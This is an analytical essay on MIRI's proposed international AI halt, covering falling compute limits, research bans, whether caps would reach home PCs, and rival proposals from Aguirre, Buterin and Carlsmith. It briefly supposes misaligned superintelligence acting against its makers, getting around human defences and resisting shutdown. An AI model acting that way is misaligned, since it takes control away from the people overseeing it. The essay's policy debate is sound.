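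The notes to the November text do mention consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues write that the list of restricted research would need updating as conditions change, for example to cover research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently, if it would threaten verification. This example concerns the design of the hardware, whereas the clause in the web draft concerned training methods that run on it. The agreement would therefore be more lenient toward home computing at first than the web draft, but the coalition could tighten it later.

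The narrower wording may also let through the steady progress that the ban is supposed to stop. If the compute needed for training falls threefold in a year, it falls by about 10% a month, which few people would call dramatic. The drafters don't seem to want to allow this, because they write in their notes that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The whitelist would keep the new methods out of monitored runs but not out of smaller ones, and enough small improvements might bring the limit down to the machines it was meant to spare. The Research Controls division could tighten the definition, but a broad ban would also cover a good deal of harmless tinkering.

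Training spread over many machines remains a concern under either wording. MIRI returned to it in April 2026 in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which examines whether covert distributed training could undermine an agreement.

### What people could still own

MIRI openly proposes limiting the chips that individuals may own. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, an answer to readers on the book's website, suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s. The authors take no joy in this and accept that something would be lost. But nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so a limit that is too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, whereas they think one that is too high would kill everyone.

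The web draft doubled the figure to sixteen, and a footnote says that sixteen is probably still safe "for some time yet". In his August talk Scher used eight and reassured his audience that "we're not talking about gaming GPUs". That would be true when the agreement started, since eight H100s have about as much computing power as 38 RTX 5090s. If the limit then fell threefold a year, a single RTX 5090 would reach it after about 3.3 years.

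At first, someone buying a gaming PC would notice little change. The November text requires governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of AI chips. According to the notes, this means sales above one H100-equivalent, which is several times as fast as a top gaming card. Scher and colleagues considered a formal register of all such chips but decided against it, partly because they don't expect many to be unaccounted for once the larger clusters are in monitored facilities.

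MIRI's view of how far the restrictions could tighten before becoming too burdensome is less settled. The contributor to the book's online appendices thought a ban on the best gaming cards would be bearable, but a ban on laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. The contributor also expected the agreement to control the desktop chips that NVIDIA markets for AI, some of which are within a factor of three of data-centre chips. The contributor held these views only weakly. If the limit of what is tolerable does lie roughly between the bans on gaming cards and laptops, the time between them is short. At threefold progress a year, the chip limit would fall from an RTX 5090 to the slow laptop in 3.8 years. At sixfold it would take 2.3 years, and at sixtyfold only one.

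MIRI's argument for setting the limit too low rather than too high is in tension with the drafters' view that monitoring laptops would be wrong, and MIRI doesn't resolve the tension. The argument compares a few frustrated hobbyists with the death of everyone. As the limit falls, it burdens many more people, but the danger stays the same. Taken literally, the argument would justify restricting laptops too if they became dangerous. The drafters rely on the research ban so that nobody has to choose between monitoring laptops and accepting that danger.

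### How long the arrangement could last

MIRI doesn't claim that the research ban would hold indefinitely. The same answer on the book's website concedes that the period in which AI takes enormous computing power "won't last forever". Even if nobody could build new language models, people could study existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works, and use that to invent algorithms efficient enough to escape monitoring. In the May 2026 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, called control of computing hardware one of the big levers for stopping superintelligence but said that it will get harder over time.

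The halt is meant to buy time for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. In the plan Scher and colleagues sketch, the world would also use the halt to work on other dangers of superintelligence, such as misuse, economic upheaval and extreme concentration of power, and would build superintelligence only after solving all of these problems. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require several years of demonstrated success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious AI project under global monitoring.

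Research to understand AI could itself undermine the halt. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that people need a radically better understanding of how AI systems work before they build a superintelligence. Researchers would presumably have to study the inner workings of existing models to get it, and MIRI expects such research to produce more efficient algorithms. The restrictions would somehow have to let researchers gain this understanding while containing the efficiency gains, but the draft has no separate rule for research that produces both.

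Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. They acknowledge that it may not be practical to maintain the agreement for as long as necessary. World leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. If research had by then made a dangerous training run possible on a few home computers, the risk from a secret project would be much greater.

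Bourgon hopes that social pressure would help stop the research. He told Clearer Thinking that surveillance to prevent superintelligence could end in something like an international police state, and that he doesn't want to live in one. But he doesn't think an agreement has to catch everyone who breaks it. He compared such an agreement to the taboo on editing genes that people pass on to their children. Tens of thousands of people could do this work alone, but scientists agreed not to, and the few who break the taboo lose their funding and their standing.

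A taboo of this kind could plausibly discourage most of the several thousand researchers MIRI worries about, since they need colleagues, salaries and somewhere to publish. But while someone who edits an embryo harms that child and perhaps its descendants, MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If a home computer were enough to build one, the taboo would fail even if only a handful of people ignored it.

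## The objection that a long halt ends in policing every computer

MIRI hopes that a research ban will keep the falling limit from reaching home computers. Its critics expect a long halt to reach home computers anyway, and see that as a reason not to start one.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, set out much of this objection in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), written for an online debate about pausing AI. By an indefinite pause he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He was unsure whether a brief pause would help, but he thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. He put the chance that society would impose an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%.

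### Barnett's argument from falling costs

Barnett expects advanced AI to become very cheap to train. Starting from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he concluded that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. A brain that performs about 10^15 operations per second would do roughly that much computing in thirty years. In 2023 it cost about $1 million. MIRI later chose 10^24 FLOP for its ban too, for different reasons.

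The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, according to Barnett. He imagines an international ban that raises the cost of producing chips by 1,000%, to eleven times its old level. Continued hardware progress would cancel the increase after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years. This estimate assumes that chips keep improving during the ban, but the MIRI draft tries to prevent such improvement.

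For algorithmic progress, Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. That is about a 2.5-fold reduction a year, a little slower than MIRI's threefold. Even at this rate, the draft's limit on unmonitored chips would fall to a single RTX 5090 in 4.7 years.

He thinks algorithms are also harder to control than chips, because progress comes mostly from small experiments and ideas that researchers share online. Stopping that progress would probably require "an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus" and police who suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech.

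Once someone had trained a human-level AI, others could copy it cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices. Barnett points to the brain, which weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts, as evidence that this is physically possible. The brain shows that a small, efficient machine can support human intelligence, but not when anyone could build one or whether it would resemble a PC.

Barnett suggests that a country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments already fail to get rid of tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller. He therefore thinks a sufficiently long pause would probably need a world government, and that a global police state may be the only way to sustain one for more than a few decades. He calls this conclusion uncertain, and he doesn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state.

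Barnett illustrates what enforcement might involve by quoting a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. Barnett adds that the damage could outlast the pause, as eastern Germans still vote differently from western Germans decades after reunification.

A legal cap that falls over time, which Barnett doesn't discuss, would bring his problem forward. At threefold progress a year, the cap would reach a gaming PC in about four or five years rather than a few decades. MIRI also starts its cap low as a precaution, so the law might restrict a home computer before anyone could build a dangerous AI on it.

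### The argument in premises

Barnett's argument and the arithmetic of the falling limit together give this case against a long halt:

1. The compute needed to train a dangerous AI keeps falling, and computing keeps getting cheaper.
2. To keep working, a halt must therefore restrict smaller and smaller amounts of compute.
3. If the halt lasts long enough, those amounts come within reach of private computers.
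4. Governments can't enforce a limit on private computers without intrusive power over the people who own them.
5. That power is worse than the risk it is meant to prevent, or else governments can't obtain it.

According to this objection, a long halt is either a mistake or bound to fail. Few critics defend every step of this argument in print, and some of them are arguing about policies quite different from MIRI's.

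Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same debate, supports premise 1 and both halves of premise 5 in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She expects a pause to become harder to enforce as training hardware gets cheaper and smaller. She also doubts that governments would include chip research in a pause, since graphics cards have many other uses. If chips' performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. But she refers readers to Barnett on the danger of tyranny, and she doesn't say that governments would have to police home computers. Most of her essay concerns a pause that only some countries join.

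Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, writes in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that people can already do AI research at home on standard consumer hardware. His objection therefore doesn't depend on a falling limit. However, his source is an article from 2016, and doing AI research at home is a long way from training a superintelligence there. His point is a bigger problem for MIRI's research ban than for a limit on training compute, because the ban might have to be enforced in homes from the start.

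The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the argument about escalation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They are writing about attempts to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and hostile states, and don't discuss MIRI's halt. They argue that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no such bottleneck and its core techniques are well known, so restrictions "will necessarily get more demanding". A single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could destabilise the whole arrangement.

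Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of such restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. MIRI has only a partial answer, because its misgivings about monitoring consumer machines don't bind a future coalition.

Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American policy research organisation, built an economic model of a similar process in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026). Each actor in the model compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring than the authorities are willing to allow, and the authorities may be unable to sustain the effort of stopping them. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy never changes.

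Collapse happens in Sytsma's model only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. He also models the cost of matching capabilities that someone has already demonstrated, which may fall faster than the cost of reaching new ones.

### Which premises the replies deny

MIRI's research ban is meant to make premise 1 false. Barnett's essay, written two years before MIRI's draft, already argues that stopping the research would itself take something like a police state. If he is right that small experiments and shared ideas drive most progress, the ban would replace intrusive control of computers with similar control of research, because governments would have to watch far more people than the few thousand specialists MIRI has in mind.

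Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because a cap set well below the dangerous level doesn't have to fall immediately. Suppose that, with the methods available when a halt starts, training a superintelligence would take 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, the cap could stay unchanged for about 4.2 years before a legal run became dangerous. But a margin only delays the need to lower the cap, and since nobody knows the real margin, a cautious government would probably start lowering it much sooner.

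People who want a short halt can accept both of these premises, but they deny that the halt has to last long enough for premise 3 to matter. Barnett doubts that a temporary halt would stay temporary. He cites Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced in 2011 after the Fukushima accident, which became part of a permanent phase-out. He expects governments to be just as reluctant to lift a halt on AI, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI is safe and developers could suddenly use all the computing power that had accumulated. But he also lists moratoriums that ended quickly, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

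Scott Alexander gives a reason to doubt premise 4 in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his review of the debate. He writes that California has effectively banned building houses, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a very competent police state. Ordinary bureaucracy can therefore stop more than one might expect. The comparison works better for data centres than for home computers, because an illegal house is visible from the street and a training run on a PC isn't. If manufacturers could build a reliable limit into every graphics card, governments might have less need to inspect people's homes.

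### Impossible or wrong

Thierer calls global bans and mass surveillance "unworkable and unwise", two claims that need different evidence. Whether enforcement is workable depends on how many secret training runs inspectors would catch, what checking each machine would cost, and whether governments would cooperate. Whether it is wise depends on how the monitoring would affect people and on the likelihood of the disaster it is meant to prevent.

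Thierer's case that a ban is unworkable is mostly about governments, which were paying for more computing power when he wrote. American agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in the 2022 fiscal year, and Britain had set aside £900 million for AI computing, including a supercomputer. He also sees no organisation that could set up, fund and run global surveillance. The spending shows what governments wanted in 2023, but it is little evidence of whether they could enforce a limit on home computers if they came to fear superintelligence as much as MIRI does.

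A reader of MIRI's post on its thresholds thought it might be possible to build a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which takes one H100 about 27 hours. An RTX 5090 at half its theoretical speed would need about eleven days. The reader considered a limit that low very impractical to enforce and concluded that MIRI should design a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing it. At threefold progress a year, a cap that started at 10^24 would fall to 10^20 in about 8.4 years.

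If enforcement is impossible, there is much less reason to fear tyranny. Alexander thinks it's silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. People might support a ban on AI, but not once it interferes with their "laptops or gaming rigs". A reader of Barnett's essay likewise replied that states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. On this view, the halt would probably end at about the time it reached consumers, but it would have delayed AI development until then.

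Barnett replied to the reader that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century. These facts suggest that oppressive government is a realistic danger, but they are weaker evidence that rival governments would work together to police every computer on Earth, as his scenario requires.

Belrose calls her opposition "disjunctive". She thinks governments are unlikely to achieve a global pause that meets its aims and that, if they did, the risk of permanent tyranny would make it harmful overall. The two claims are consistent, but nobody can count both harms in full, since monitoring that never happens doesn't oppress anyone. The worst outcome would be a partial failure, in which governments could build a vast surveillance system and still miss the few people who matter. Thierer warns of roughly this,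 writing that mass surveillance wouldn't necessarily contain the danger but would enable repressive control of communication and movement.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) broadly favour governing AI through computing power, but concede that poorly scoped versions carry risks to privacy and could centralise power. Thierer went much further in a later blog post, warning of "an all-out war on computation" and arguing that policymakers were close to accepting a real danger of authoritarian control over computing and science to avoid a hypothetical danger from AI.

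Barnett agreed that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, and that this would matter if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was far too weak. He based this largely on GPT-4, which seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult does. His judgement was about the models of 2023, and anyone relying on it now would need to reassess it for newer ones.

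A rough calculation shows how the practical and moral questions interact. Let *q* be the chance that AI causes human extinction without enforcement, *s* the chance that enforcement would prevent this, *t* the chance that enforcement leads to permanent global tyranny, and *h* how bad that tyranny would be as a fraction of extinction. Ignoring all other costs and benefits, enforcement is worth it if

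*s* × *q* > *t* × *h*

Suppose tyranny would be half as bad as extinction and enforcement has a 20% chance of producing it, so the right-hand side is 0.1. If enforcement works 90% of the time, it is worthwhile when the chance of extinction exceeds about 11%. If it works only 20% of the time, that threshold rises to 50%. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, so with these invented numbers he would favour enforcement in the first case and oppose it in the second. Someone nearly certain of extinction would favour it in both.

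Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably use a much lower *q*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment, where an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They accept that restricting access to AI might help contain a superintelligence, but they worry more about people using AI for their own ends, a problem that central control would make worse by concentrating power.

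### The same problem without a halt

The objection counts against a halt only if the alternatives avoid the same difficulty. The compute needed for training would fall without a halt too, and probably faster. A commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that learning to make safe AI is unlikely to make unsafe AI impossible. If a home computer could eventually train something that might kill everyone, a government that had never halted AI would also have to decide whether to police home computers.

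Barnett suggests requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and requiring a licence to deploy powerful AI. The licence requirement would be about as hard to enforce on home computers as a ban. But he expects most advanced AIs to be more ethical than most people, so he can tolerate some unlicensed ones, while MIRI can't tolerate any because it fears even a single superintelligence.

Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, which means strengthening society to withstand attacks no matter who has the AI. Laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, and governments could pay security experts to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids. Sytsma similarly recommends using the time gained from controls to protect the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI becomes common.

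These defences don't require anyone to monitor home computers, and they are a real alternative to a halt if the danger is people misusing AI. They are less convincing against a superintelligence, which would be better than humans at finding ways around defences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that making AI more widely available would help society cope with the risks they consider likely, but they accept that it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

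## The case for a halt that ends before the limit reaches consumers

Some people who want to restrain AI accept that limits on computing power weaken with time. They would rely on the limits while they still work, and end the halt before the limits reach private machines. Such a halt gives people a limited number of years, so a lot depends on how they use them and on what has to happen before the halt can end. The MIRI draft's chip limit would reach a top gaming PC in only about four years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and in about two and a half if they improve sixfold.

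### Starting with a higher cap

A higher cap takes longer to fall to the level of a home computer. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limiting training to 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times the limit in MIRI's ban and was more than anyone had used when he wrote. He would also limit a running AI to 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s. The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, and he leaves less powerful AI to liability law and licensing. Companies could keep building "tool AI" as long as it didn't combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence.

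Aguirre expects that the caps won't affect most consumers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through those companies, without intrusive surveillance. Any cluster faster than 10^18 operations per second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing.

But the scheme leaves out home computers only because they are slow compared with data centres. Aguirre warns that as chips get faster, it will cover smaller clusters and perhaps even single graphics cards, and that better algorithms may call for a lower cap. In his example of how the scheme could work, an international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could guarantee that larger systems were safe.

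If the agency lowered all three of his limits in step with algorithmic progress, they would reach an RTX 5090 after these times. The training figures are based on the card running 16-bit arithmetic at half speed for a year.

| Limit | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's training ban, 10^24 FLOP | 5.2 years | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Aguirre's training cap, 10^27 FLOP | 11.5 years | 7.0 years | 3.1 years |
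| Aguirre's speed cap, 10^20 operations per second | 11.9 years | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre's permission threshold, 10^18 operations per second | 7.7 years | 4.7 years | 2.1 years |

The higher training cap gives home computers about six more years at threefold progress, but it also allows much more powerful AI from the start. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a superintelligence, the cap fails on the first day.

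Aguirre's way of counting could also affect home users sooner than the table suggests. His cap covers all the computation behind an AI's output, including the training of the original model if the AI was fine-tuned, or of the larger model it learned from if it was distilled. A cap that started at 10^27 and fell by a factor of three each year would drop below the training total of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B after 4.8 years. Anyone still running that open-weight model would then be over the cap, however slow their computer. To avoid this, the agency would need to exempt old models.

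### Switching off industrial chips for a year or two

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would exempt consumer hardware. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) first recommends making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

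Manufacturers would build a security chip into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would run only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every device, so nobody could keep their own chips running while switching off a rival's.

Buterin wants to avoid "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops", and he expects the weekly check to be so annoying that people would resist extending it to their own machines. His plan also has no cap that has to be lowered over time, because the chips are either on or off. He repeated the idea in December 2025 in reply to US senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to pause construction of large AI data centres. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he again distinguished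 very large clusters from consumer-grade hardware.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez then announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres until safeguards are in place (Bloomberg Government, *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez*, 2026). Their moratorium would also leave home computers alone, but putting the safeguards in place might take much longer than Buterin's two years.

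Buterin calls his plan a temporary stopgap because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do anything a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He gives no source for the five-year figure, which implies very fast progress. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is about a million times as fast as a gaming laptop with an RTX 5090. Chips and algorithms together would have to improve about sixteenfold a year to close that gap in five years. If they improved threefold a year, closing it would take nearly thirteen years.

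If progress were sixteenfold a year and continued during the cut, developers would make up for a 90% loss of computing power in about ten months and a 99% loss in about twenty. Progress would probably slow, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Even so, Buterin's rule of thumb suggests that the cut couldn't work for much longer than he wants it to last.

### How long limits could hold

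In a March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how long restraint could work. Barnett used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, but the essay gives his own views. His argument is about restraint in general and doesn't depend on a particular cap or on an exemption for consumer devices, but he suggests that limits on computing power could tighten as algorithms improve.

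Carlsmith's arithmetic uses the same 2024 study as MIRI's threefold rate. If the leading developer stops and a rogue project with 10% of its computing power carries on, the rogue project catches up in a little over two years. With 1% of the computing power, it needs about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a halt, but AI systems that do research could speed up that improvement.

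On the same assumptions, a single RTX 5090 would take more than twelve years to catch up with a project that had 100,000 H100s. Secret clusters would therefore threaten the halt long before home computers did. MIRI's limits reach a gaming PC sooner than that only because they start far below the frontier.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. He is much less hopeful about a halt lasting decades, because each country would have to check that its rivals weren't secretly improving their algorithms. He calls this difficulty a "potentially fatal" barrier. Surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret projects would frighten him much more than the monitoring of chips. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research, because researchers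 can make the easiest discoveries first.

### What could end the halt in time

Most people hope the halt will end with a proven way to align advanced AI. MIRI suggests waiting for several years of demonstrated success. If that means three years, and the chip limit reaches a gaming PC after 3.9 years, researchers would have to find a working method within the first eleven months. At sixfold progress, they would need a working method when the halt begins. The halt therefore can't plausibly end this way before the limit reaches consumers, unless the research ban slows the limit's fall.

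Carlsmith would accept a lower standard of proof. During a halt, about 0.75% of people would still die each year, and he puts the chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year. A safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points.

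Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk starts at 30% and that another year of halt is justified only if it removes at least one percentage point. If research halves the remaining risk each year, the halt should last four years and leave a risk of about 2%. If research removes only a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the halt should last nine years and leave about 4%. At threefold progress, the first halt would end at about the time MIRI's chip limit reached a gaming PC, and the second would end five years later.

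Research might also speed up. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do most of the work. The halt would then have to allow those systems to exist and use plenty of computing power, and someone would first have to make them safe enough to trust. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof that a system will, for instance, always let a human shut it down. People can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he thinks AI could help extend this to far more complicated ones, though he calls the plan very ambitious. Either approach might succeed within four years, but it would be reckless to count on it.

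Governments could instead hand the development of advanced AI to a single supervised project. Aguirre endorses a plan of this kind, *A Narrow Path*, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own. The project could be ready in time if governments prepared it before the halt. If they began negotiating only after the halt had started, it would probably be late, since the European Union took about three and a half years to get its AI Act from proposal to law.

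The project would still have to find a way to build superintelligence safely. It might also shorten the halt, because rivals such as the United States and China would have to share their most sensitive methods, which could then leak to secret projects. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it might concentrate power, and a single project would concentrate it more than separate national programmes under common rules.

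Yudkowsky and Soares would use the halt to make people more intelligent, so that the enhanced people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any biological method to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it and create the enhanced people, who would then need time to do the research. Another route is to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Such copies could work faster than people and in large numbers, but Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far away, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up both routes, but neither is likely to be ready before MIRI's limits reach a gaming PC. Anyone who prefers to end the halt this way therefore needs a research ban that works.

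Buterin would use the time to build better defences. He wants computers that are harder to hack, faster detection and prevention of pandemics, and tools that help people resist manipulation. Unlike the other exits, defences do some good even if nobody finishes them. Some, such as air filters in public buildings, could be in use within a year or two, but the full programme would take much longer. Buterin's own story about a city that easily stops a new virus is set in 2042, seventeen years after he wrote it.

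### Whether a halt has to last decades

A commenter on MIRI's agreement accepted that the world might need to halt for decades, but not that it will. They thought a ban on AI research would be a mistake because it would greatly slow alignment research, which needs money, talented people, computing power for experiments, and capable AIs to study and to use as assistants, as well as time. The commenter wanted researchers to work out what they could do safely, then study the most capable models they could with minimal risk.

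One reply was that the international body could give safety researchers more computing power when they showed they needed it. Another was that a treaty would take at least a year to agree, and more likely three. By then AI would be about as capable as it could safely be, so researchers would gain little from letting it advance further, and they could still get a lot of help from the models they had.

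Dropping the research ban would also leave less time before the limit reached consumers. With sixfold annual progress, MIRI's chip limit would reach an RTX 5090 in 2.4 years, compared with about eleven if a ban slowed progress to 1.5-fold. Without the ban, alignment research would have to go more than four times as fast to achieve as much in the time available. That is a demanding requirement, though it might be possible to meet if AI assistants turn out to be as useful as Carlsmith hopes.

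MIRI tells people who want a shorter halt that nobody can promise to solve alignment on a schedule. Experts disagree widely about how hard the problem is, and even a proposed solution would be difficult to trust. World leaders could still end the agreement early if they decided a shorter halt was enough. MIRI's argument is a good reason not to fix an end date in advance, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter, because the research ban would apply from the beginning and might itself lengthen the halt.

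*Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”*, from the 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes a global halt of several decades as a workable way to survive and argues that there is no prospect of solving alignment in three years. It also argues that governments should be free to ban models of GPT-4's size later, as algorithms improve. It still supports a short pause, mainly because even six extra months would give governments more time to act.

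A reader replied that a pause with a known end date could make things worse. Companies would go on building data centres and collecting data, then use everything they had learned to train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. They would be less willing to invest if each new model needed approval that might be refused.

A halt that ends only when AI is safe avoids this problem, but nobody can guarantee that it will end before the limit reaches home computers. If it doesn't, governments will have to choose between restricting PCs and lifting the halt while AI is still dangerous. Carlsmith would rather keep reviewing the costs and benefits than decide in advance, and he thinks it might make sense to change the safety standard if unapproved projects were catching up.

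## Whether research restrictions could keep the limit from falling

MIRI relies on its research ban to keep the limit from falling to the level of home computers. The ban is more likely to work if algorithmic progress requires large data centres, big companies or scientific journals, which governments can regulate. Governments would have much more trouble regulating a few people with ordinary machines.

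### What past discoveries cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, estimated how much computation researchers had used to make past discoveries. (He is not Matthew Barnett, who objects to an indefinite pause.) He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each one, he used the original paper to calculate the total FLOP used to train all the researchers' models and the combined speed of their chips.

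Many of the discoveries took little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. An RTX 5090 running at half its theoretical speed could do that much arithmetic in four and a half days. Nine of the 36 improvements used a negligible number of FLOP. Most of those nine were better ways of running the same calculations, which researchers can check without training a whole model, though they often need many chips at once.

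Peter Barnett then asked how many of the discoveries would have been possible under a strict cap. Limiting researchers to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half. So would limiting them to eight H100s. He concluded that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His catalogue also gives a count for the MIRI draft's own limits and for a gaming PC:

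| Ceiling | Discoveries that fit under it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in total | 24 of 36 |
| 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a year on one RTX 5090 | 23 of 36 |
| Chips no faster than 16 H100s | 15 of the 23 with known hardware |
| Chips no faster than one RTX 5090 | 5 of the 23 with known hardware |

Even this overstates how much the draft's training limits would block, because the limits apply to each training run, while the FLOP figures here cover all the runs in a paper. Researchers could also have used slower chips for longer, or planned their experiments more carefully. On the other hand, published papers leave out failed experiments, and they often leave out the later work showing that a method still helps in a large model. The study also omits post-training and whatever the leading companies have kept secret.

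Discoveries have come to require more compute. Among those that used a significant amount, the FLOP required rose about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight discoveries from 2024 took more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with five of the 28 earlier ones. If the trend continued, the median discovery in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would then stop many more discoveries. Researchers may be running out of ideas that need little compute, or people with more chips may just be running bigger experiments, which Peter Barnett thinks is at least part of the explanation.

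### Whether the gains need large training runs

Making a discovery and benefiting from it can require very different amounts of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important improvements save proportionally more compute as training runs get larger. They defined the gain from a new method as a function *f*(*C*), so that if the old method needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new one needs *C* / *f*(*C*). Most earlier estimates treat *f* as a constant.

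They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the main design for language models before the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated a 352-fold saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text cut the compute needed by another 3.7 times. The other improvements they counted, whose savings didn't depend on scale, together cut it by only 2.6 times.

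Multiplied together, these account for a gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 study behind MIRI's threefold rate found a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. If the halt froze the size of training runs and nobody found another improvement like the transformer, only the 2.6-fold part would continue, which is about 1.1-fold a year over eleven years. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Such limits could also make discoveries harder to recognise, because an important new method may look unremarkable in a small test.

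This is the most encouraging evidence for MIRI, but it protects home computers less than it first seems to. Gundlach and colleagues found little progress at a scale of around 10^16 FLOP, which an RTX 5090 can do in under two minutes. In a year the card can do 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is large by the standards of this research and about a quarter of the compute at which the transformer's estimated advantage is 352-fold. That estimate is also a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the study leaves out post-training and reasoning.

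Another measurement suggests faster progress at a fixed, modest scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports in a footnote that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training performance 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the figure doesn't include the switch from LSTMs. The model's 1.5 billion parameters would fit on one RTX 5090. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also describes several improvements that help even with very little computing power, including FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, a central step in the transformer.

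### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Suppose a halt took away researchers' chips but some of them carried on in secret. Whether they made progress would depend on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort *F* as a combination of research compute *K* and labour *L*:

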